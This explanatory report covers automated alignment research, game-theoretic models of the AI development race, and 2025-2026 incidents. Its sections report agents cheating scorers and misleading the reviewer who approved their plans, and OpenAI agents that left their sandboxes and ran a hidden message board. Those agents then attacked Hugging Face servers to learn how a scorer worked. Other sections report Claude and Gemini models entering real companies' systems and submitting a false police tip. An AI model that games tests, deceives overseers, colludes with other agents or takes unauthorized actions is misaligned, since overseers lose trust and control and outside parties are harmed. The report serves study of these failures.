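The order in which AI abilities arrive could also help. MacAskill and Moorhouse think companies have a lot of choice over this order, and want them to build forecasting tools, argument checkers and negotiation aids early. During a fast takeoff, having a useful ability even a few months sooner could matter a great deal. So far the order has been only partly favourable. Models became good at programming early, which helps safety experiments but also capability research. They are much worse at deciding what to test. When models designed evaluations for METR's staff in November, the staff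 found none of them useful.

### Alignment research by AI in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on a small-scale version of people supervising superhuman AI. A weak model teaches a stronger one, and researchers look for a way to bring out the student's full ability despite the poor teaching. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it reaches its full ability. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. However, The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared in production.

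Chen and colleagues did more to check that improvements would carry over. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The score was a geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers hid one more benchmark from them entirely.

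For all ten failures, the agents' best method improved results on the hidden benchmark, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the failures did not disappear; in two runs on sycophancy, the full set-up closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap to a perfect score.

The agents also took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers, but the comparison favored the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and therefore partly luck. Starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results, but they had already read the published literature, which contains many human ideas.

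A smaller trial came closer to the plan of having one generation of models align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tested over 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 training examples and reached 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. However, Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that produced the final score, whereas the researchers reserved that audit for the final test in the main experiments. The early version of Opus had also already received some alignment training.

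Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. The rate may be low partly because honest work was succeeding. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, according to an Anthropic figure that Bowkis and colleagues cite. Unsolved alignment problems might be more like those tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the 39 cases, so the count would leave out any cheating that this model fails to recognise.

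AI agents do worse when no benchmark can score their work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents wrote two papers that both deserved rejection. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents did not reconsider their data or methods and gave too much weight to the one lenient review. The other AI reviews were far less favourable, so AI might be better at judging research than at doing it. But the reviewers saw only these two bad papers, so we can't tell whether they recognised poor work or would have rejected good papers too.

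### Who checks the work?

Bowkis and colleagues think that automated alignment research could fail even if no agent is scheming. It is easy to check whether a program runs, but some research tasks have no clear criteria, and even experts make systematic errors in judging them. A safety case depends on at least two such tasks: deciding what a test on a proxy implies about a real model, and combining many uncertain results into one estimate of risk. Physicists made a comparable mistake when they believed for decades that an aether carried light waves, and later experiments corrected it. If people wrongly conclude that a superintelligence is safe, they may discover the error only after deploying it.

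Reviewers may find an AI's errors harder to catch than a human colleague's. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Using many agents does not solve this, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 50 percent chance of wrongly clearing a scheming model. If their errors are independent, all ten clear it about one time in a thousand. Now suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that all ten share a false assumption that would lead them to clear the model. The chance that all ten are wrong is then just over 10 percent, about a hundred times as high. A reviewer who only counted favourable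 studies could not tell the two situations apart.

Human researchers share assumptions too, and in a short transition period they would have little time to question them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI research could contain more undetected errors than human research, but they have not measured this. They suggest testing agents on finished research projects that the agents have not seen, since experts already know the answers. Such tests could show which parts of alignment research people can safely hand over to AI. The experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest starting with problems for which people have already built several good benchmarks.

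### The software-flaw backlog

Checking is easier in software security than in alignment, because a reviewer can often reproduce a flaw. Even so, AI has produced more findings than people can handle. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model, so they can look for flaws in critical software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and records them in a public ledger.

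In November the security firm VulnCheck reviewed that ledger. According to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, it counted 217 flaws marked as fixed. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers, the people who look after a piece of open-source software. On these figures, maintainers had fixed about one reported flaw in 23. The dashboard that Anthropic publishes with the ledger gives the earlier stages as of 2 November:

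| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that Claude produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly by Anthropic, possibly including false positives | 3,225 |

The outside firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the possible flaws, and Anthropic says human review limits the pace. The gap between findings and recorded fixes is growing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes.

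The figure of 4,866 is not a count of dangerous flaws left open, because some reports are mistaken and others may be too recent for anyone to have dealt with them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The ratio also doesn't measure Glasswing as a whole. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks had contained over five times as many patches as usual.

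VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which it calls reported. That comparison means little, because the larger number counts every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it (Anthropic, 2026, dashboard glossary), and most of these have never reached a maintainer. But the 217 may overstate how much safer users are. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a repair reaches the project's code, and users remain exposed until they install it.

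The backlog does show that making flaws easier to find with AI is of limited use without people to check and fix them. Better filtering helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Paying maintainers would help too. AI can also write repairs, but someone still has to check that they don't break anything. Meanwhile, attackers can use similar models to look for the same flaws.

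### The same agents also speed up the danger

Agents that speed up safety research will also speed up capability research, probably by more. As Bowkis and colleagues explain, a developer can train a model, score its capabilities on a benchmark, and try again, but nobody can directly measure whether a model is aligned. Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

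Suppose that at the present pace, a dangerous system and a good enough safety case for it are both 36 months away. If AI makes capability research three times as fast and safety research twice as fast, the system arrives in 12 months and the safety case in 18. The safety case is ready a year and a half sooner than it would have been without AI, but six months after the system arrives. A company could close this gap by moving AI agents and compute from capability research to safety, or by holding the system back until the safety case was ready. Either would slow the company down relative to its rivals.

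## Why do developers hurry when all of them would be safer going slower?

A company that holds back a finished system bears the loss alone, while everyone shares the extra safety. How much delay it will accept depends on what it could gain by coming first and on what it expects its rivals to do. Economists and game theorists have modeled this choice. Competition speeds developers up in these models, but the models differ on whether greater danger would slow them down.

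### Two developers and one prize

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model of two states that works equally well for two companies. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each developer either works carefully or hurries by moving resources away from reducing risk, and exactly one reaches AGI first.

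Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first, but a developer who hurries against a careful rival comes first 75 percent of the time. If either of them hurries, the resulting danger costs both of them the same amount. The average payoffs are then:

| What the developers do | Payoffs if the danger costs each of them 1 | Payoffs if the danger costs each of them 3 |
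| --- | --- | --- |
| Both are careful | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| The first hurries, the second is careful | 7 and 3 | 5 and 1 |
| Both hurry | 5 and 5 | 3 and 3 |

When the danger from hurrying subtracts 1 point, each developer does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. A developer that hurries gets 7 points instead of 6 against a careful rival, and 5 instead of 3 against a rival that hurries. Both therefore hurry and get 5, although each would get 6 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

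When the danger reduces payoffs by 3, a developer who is sure that the rival will be careful holds back, because that yields 6 rather than 5. But a developer who expects the rival to hurry also hurries, because that yields 3 rather than 1. Both developers holding back and both hurrying are therefore stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on trust. Holding back becomes the better response to a careful rival once the reduction exceeds 2, because hurrying adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning a prize worth 8 more than second place, an expected gain of 2.

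*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* expresses this threshold as a probability of doom. Suppose nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence, and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. A developer whose rival is holding back should then hold back too if the chance of doom is above 1 in 10. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 100. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. Fear of losing makes a developer less willing to trust an agreement, but gives it no reason to break one that the rival is keeping. A commenter on the post objects that a leader who would otherwise die of old age might value winning very highly. If winning were as good as doom is bad, the threshold would be 50 percent.

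*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concludes the opposite, that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone. The table shows why both conclusions can be right. Against a rival who hurries, hurrying scores 2 higher than caution whether the danger subtracts 1 or 3, because the developer suffers that loss either way. *Strategic Preemption* describes a race already under way, in which the rival will deploy whatever happens. Greater danger encourages restraint only if a developer's own restraint could help avert the catastrophe.

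Caution could make a difference even against a reckless rival if every hurried project added to the danger. Suppose each one lowered both developers' payoffs by 3. Two developers who both hurried would get 0 each, while a careful one facing a reckless rival would get 1. Caution would then be best whatever the rival did. This assumption seems more realistic for accidents, since two carelessly built systems create two chances of disaster. The added danger matters less if the first superintelligence determines everything that follows.

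Developers also make this choice more than once. In Abraham and colleagues' model, they choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose the danger counts as a loss of 1, progress before AGI is worth the same whatever they choose, and each developer will hurry for good once the other has done so. A developer that hurries now gains 1 if AGI arrives in this round, but loses 1 if it arrives later, after both have started to hurry. Staying cautious is therefore better for each developer as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the current round is below one half. A round is in effect the time a developer needs to notice that its rival has sped up and to respond. Caution is easier to maintain while AGI is several rounds away, and it may collapse near the end of the transition period.

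### How much safety would a team give up?

Real developers choose how many precautions to take, not simply whether to hurry. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model of that choice for any number of teams. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. A large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
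2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first AI.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's precautions count.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

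If two teams with μ = 1 don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and choose the same safety level s, each wins half the time. If one team then lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster becomes one point more likely. So the team gains from cutting safety as long as s × e is more than 1/2. With full enmity (e = 1), both teams stop at s = 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

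For n teams, the same reasoning gives s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Five teams with full enmity choose a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance falls to zero. Because the formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, halving either one improves safety by the same amount.

Disaster is more likely when teams know how their rivals are doing. If every team's capability is public, the leader can see how many precautions it can take without losing its place. With μ = 1 and full enmity, it sets its safety level equal to its lead. The average lead between two teams is 1/3, so the chance of disaster is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when capabilities are private. With five teams, the average lead is 1/6 and the chance of disaster is 83 percent.

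The one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger arises when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1 percent to 0.5 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues think that dividing teams would help only in very specific situations, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

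*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the general rule with a more recent model. In the model, all firms race once their number exceeds a critical level, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. This is because dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

### Gan's model of shared danger

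Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds danger and rivals to the model of the takeoff period, in which the capability index F climbs from 0 to 1. The *hazard*, λ, is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per month, given that none has occurred yet:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The first term, h(F), is the danger from using models at the current level, which adds up month by month. The second is the danger from the speed of advance, because each step means training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both. When companies use 5 percent of their compute for safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month. A year of this research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

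Adding up the hazard over the whole takeoff period gives H, and the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

For example, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent.

The 75 percent figure is an assumption that Gan took from the AI Futures Project, which had reached it by judgement. Gan scaled the hazard to match it, so the results illustrate how competition changes the danger but are not evidence of how large the danger is.

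In this model, delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow, but it also leaves dangerous AI systems in use for longer. If people learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would only add danger, and even perfectly coordinated companies would not do it.

Gan then considers three companies that each choose what share of their compute to spend on capability research, while the share for safety stays at 5 percent. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three. Half of the industry's value goes to the company that wins commercial leadership, and moving faster improves a company's chance of winning. A company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance, compared with one third if all three are level.

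One more month of delay costs a racing company 2.75 percent of what it expects to earn. Only 0.25 points of this come from receiving its profits later. The other 2.5 come from a lower chance of winning the contest. In return the industry becomes safer, but each company counts only the danger to its own profits, which is a third of the total. The rest is the *hazard externality*, the part of the danger created by one developer's speed that falls on everyone else. The month is therefore worth waiting for only if it cuts the hazard by three times 2.75 percent, or 8.25 percent. (A cut of 1 percent means that H falls by 0.01.)

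If a common rule slows all three companies together, nobody's chance of winning changes, and they count all of the danger. They will then accept another month for a cut of only 0.25 percent. The results below include two intermediate cases, each with one of the two forces removed:

| Case | Cut in hazard needed to justify a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
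| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies race | 8.25% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each counts all the danger from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| They choose separately, but speed doesn't help to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Gan splits the 8.25 percent into 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for the hazard externality and 7.5 for the contest. The contest's share is so large partly because a company ignores two thirds of the danger, which triples the 2.5 percent a month it loses to the contest. These two effects multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between them.

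Removing the contest before the externality closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule, while removing it after the externality closes 39 percent, for an average of 65 percent. If the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75 percent, the average falls to 44 percent and the externality becomes the larger cause of the gap. Under that assumption, the common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 25 percent to 3.8 percent.

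The model cannot show that companies actually race for the prize. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half of their compute on capability research, then calculated how strongly speed must affect who wins to make them spend that much. No effect is strong enough if a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, or if its chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent.

The common rule in the table also comes close to halting capability research, cutting its share of compute by a factor of about 800. The takeoff still finishes in 69 months because total compute grows about 2,900-fold in the meantime, but investors seem unlikely to keep paying for that many chips. If the rule can delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe falls only to 47 percent.

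One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a shared rule would. If one company cuts its research to 0.06 percent of its compute, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, and the careful company gives up most of its chance of winning. The risk also depends on the number of companies, as Armstrong and colleagues found too. The chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing companies and 81 percent with four or five.

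Companies would also slow down if all of them published their capability findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Each company's research would advance all three equally, so each would weigh the whole danger against its own gain from finishing sooner and choose the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work secret, so part of the contest would remain. Foreign rivals, which Gan's model leaves out, could also use the findings.

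### When would a leader pause?

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that watch each other and can change speed at any time. These conditions make *pacing* possible without a government. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve, without necessarily stopping.

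Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and other preparation, rises at a fixed speed g. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment, and the hazard never falls as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's capability at a lower rate β.

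Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and suppose the firms are level with each other and with the threshold. If both race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g) × (α − β), or 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up (1 − g) × α, or 1, of its growth. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two numbers with an effective hazard, which summarises the danger of racing forever in one constant rate. They first consider firms whose strategies depend only on where both firms and the threshold stand now:

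- If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing pays even when both firms do it, and permanent pacing can't be an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither firm gains by changing its strategy alone.
- If it is between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Strictly between those limits, both firms would prefer pacing.
- If it is above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing at all times isn't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

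Firms can also base their strategies on the whole history of the race, for example by punishing a rival that has broken an understanding. This makes cooperation possible in more cases. Perpetual racing is still the only possible outcome if the effective hazard is below 0.5 and the firms care little enough about distant profits, which in this example means that their discount rate and the effective hazard add up to more than 5. Even when racing is best for the firms, it is not necessarily best for anyone else, because the firms count only their own lost profits.

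In the middle range, the result depends on expectations. In one example, the effective hazard is 0.9, and the leader is exactly at the safety threshold with a small lead. If the leader expects the follower to slow down once it catches up, the leader slows down too, and both stay safe permanently. If the leader expects the follower to keep racing, slowing down until the follower catches up earns the leader 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. The leader then starts a permanent race for a gain of about 1.5 percent.

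A leader that is not too far above the safety threshold may stop completely and wait for safety or its rival to catch up. The farther above it is, the longer it would have to wait, and it would remain in danger and lose growth the whole time. A leader far above the threshold therefore races forever, even though it is in more danger than one just above it. Firms that hope to pause later may find that pausing is no longer in their interest.

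Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose a firm's new models stay hidden for six months before it deploys them. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races during those months gains a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival can react. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could shorten the delay.

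Armstrong and colleagues find instead that knowing about rivals increases the danger. In their model, each team chooses a safety level once and cannot respond to the others' choices, so knowledge only helps the leader to cut its precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up. Frontier companies can also respond to each other, which favours openness, but only if they use what they learn to keep each other slow. A company that merely discovers that its rival is close behind may hurry more.

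### People playing the race

All of these models assume that developers calculate well. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar position. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other company.

In every round, each of the two players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe one 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. When the game ended, the player who had gone farther won 100 points, worth £2. If they tied, each got 50 points.

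A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything. Someone who had always chosen the unsafe option faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version of the game. Someone who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk.

From the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They had also predicted that people who like risk in general would choose the unsafe option at a different rate from others, but found no clear effect. They added the 10 percent version after seeing early results.

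The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's last choice. If that had been unsafe, the odds were about 2.4 times as high. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.11). When a player had just chosen unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated effect of a lead was in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

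The design may also explain why a higher maximum risk had so little effect. Against a rival who always chose safe, a single unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win the 100 points, and even in the most dangerous version that choice carried only a 10 percent risk of a setback. Because a setback hurt only the winner, the experiment tested competition for first place without any risk of harm to others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up in which frontier language models play the same race, describes the models' strategies as more extreme than people's.

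Players' choices depended on the rival's last move, which fits the models in which restraint depends on trust. This also suggests that one careless release could lead to others, though players who risk a few pounds over about ten rounds are in a very different position from a company with a board, regulators and thousands of staff.

### What the models leave out

Fines, reputation and sharing the prize could each make caution more profitable than these models assume. In the first payoff table, where the danger counts as a loss of 1, a fine of more than 1 for hurrying would make a developer hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same. A fine of more than 2 would make caution the best choice whatever the rival did. A reputation for caution that was worth as much would have the same effect. Sharing the prize would also help, up to a point. If the winner had to give the loser more than 2,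 each developer would hold back when it was sure the other would.

Legal liability could work like the fine. In the two-player model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, liability stops premature deployment once it reaches twice the damage each player would suffer, because the damage falls on both. The paper acknowledges that nobody could collect the money after an existential disaster, but argues that the same alignment failures also cause smaller disasters, and that the fear of paying for those would discourage unsafe deployment in general. However, the risk of being bankrupted by liability may do little to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt anyway if it loses the race.

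Accidents could also reduce the value of hurrying. Abraham and colleagues note that minor accidents might cause a public backlash and erase the hurried developer's lead. They add that coming second could sometimes be better than coming first, if followers can benefit from the leader's work.

All of these models treat a company as one decision-maker, so they leave out pressure from staff. Skilled researchers are scarce, and many of them worry about speed. Fudenberg and Koh cite a July 2026 statement in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. If employees would leave over a reckless release, a company could lose more from it than the models suggest, although employees who own shares also gain if their company wins.

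Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that such pressures can create a "Race to the Top". He means that a company shows responsible practices are possible and puts other companies at a disadvantage if they don't adopt them, not that it races to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen similar effects among customers and in the media, and rivals can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

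This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is a chief executive's testimony about his own strategy, and companies may show interest in a practice without adopting it. It probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that take little time, such as publishing a risk assessment. Waiting six months to release a model is a much bigger sacrifice. Amodei accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also admits that his strategy contains a tension, because a company has more influence on others if it leads, but its lead speeds up the whole field.

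Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much a race to the top could achieve if it improved safety work without changing the contest. If every company raised its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. But the companies would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute. With the same safety research and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent. Amodei still defends the race to the top, but now also wants legislation to limit the speed of frontier development.

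## Have companies rushed in practice?

One sign that a company has rushed is that it gives testers less time as its models become more dangerous, or brings a release forward because of a rival. Other signs are publishing safety documents late, weakening a promise, or continuing to run a system with a fault that staff have already seen. There are possible examples of each from 2025 and 2026. Speed alone doesn't show that a company has rushed, since better tools can shorten testing without making it worse, and two companies can release models on the same day by coincidence.

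### Testing times, releases and promises

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. People familiar with the work blamed competition for the change. OpenAI said that automated tests had made evaluation more efficient. Both explanations could be right, but automated tests mostly look for problems people have already thought of.

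The evidence on release dates is weaker. In December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, though one of its executives said the code red had not determined the date. On 5 February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. The timing suggests that the companies watch each other closely, but it doesn't show that either skipped a test. However, Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that a watchdog group claimed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's new AI safety law, and that OpenAI denies this.

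Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, until 16 April. Google called the March version experimental, but the public could use it. For those 22 days, outsiders could not check what Google had tested.

Two companies also weakened their safety promises. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors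 were "blazing ahead". These changes are good evidence of competitive pressure because both companies pointed to rivals to explain them, but they don't show that any particular model became less safe.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of the period began inside OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI runs models in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to limit what a model can reach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software service on 12 May 2026, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent leaving such a note and several cases of unauthorized internet access, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not understand how much the agents were communicating.

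On 27 June a security tool alerted OpenAI staff to agents using the service as a message board. The staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity caused the service to fail. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one known route and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. By 8 July OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests, and agents set up a new board the same day.

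METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can attack vulnerable software. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer.

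On 11 July that search led them to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. METR found that agents recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but more than 90 percent of those already established on the board joined quickly. A few refused. Axios reported that agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack gained them nothing in the test. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

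Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, as KQED reported, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. The agents spent the following days breaking into more of OpenAI's research systems, until a security alert on 19 July led staff to investigate and start stopping the tests. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July. The disclosure came quickly once OpenAI understood the attack, but more than seven weeks after staff first saw warning signs and 24 days after the June alert.

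METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well safeguards worked, so the public account of the missing oversight comes mainly from OpenAI. The company had monitors that read models' written reasoning, and it used them on many large training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. It also ran the tests without the protections used in its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In later trials, the instructions and software used for ChatGPT made agents less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

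OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. METR's account is also limited, because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

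### Similar failures elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began searching 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that an outside partner had built the tests and that a misunderstanding had left them connected to the internet. The models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic began notifying the organisations on 27 July, and the two it had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

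In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to several hundred rows of a real company's data and kept going after recognising the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it realised the company was not part of the exercise.

The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic had first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it revised that explanation after further experiments, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that they were not in a simulation and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic says it based its early claims on a limited analysis because it wanted to disclose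 the incidents quickly.

Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests, Axios reports. In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, according to the Indian Express. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. He argues that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

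In a smaller case, the known delay in reporting was longer. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to the Associated Press's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The tip did little damage, but the error would have been harder to correct if detectives had acted on it in the meantime.

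### California's suit against OpenAI

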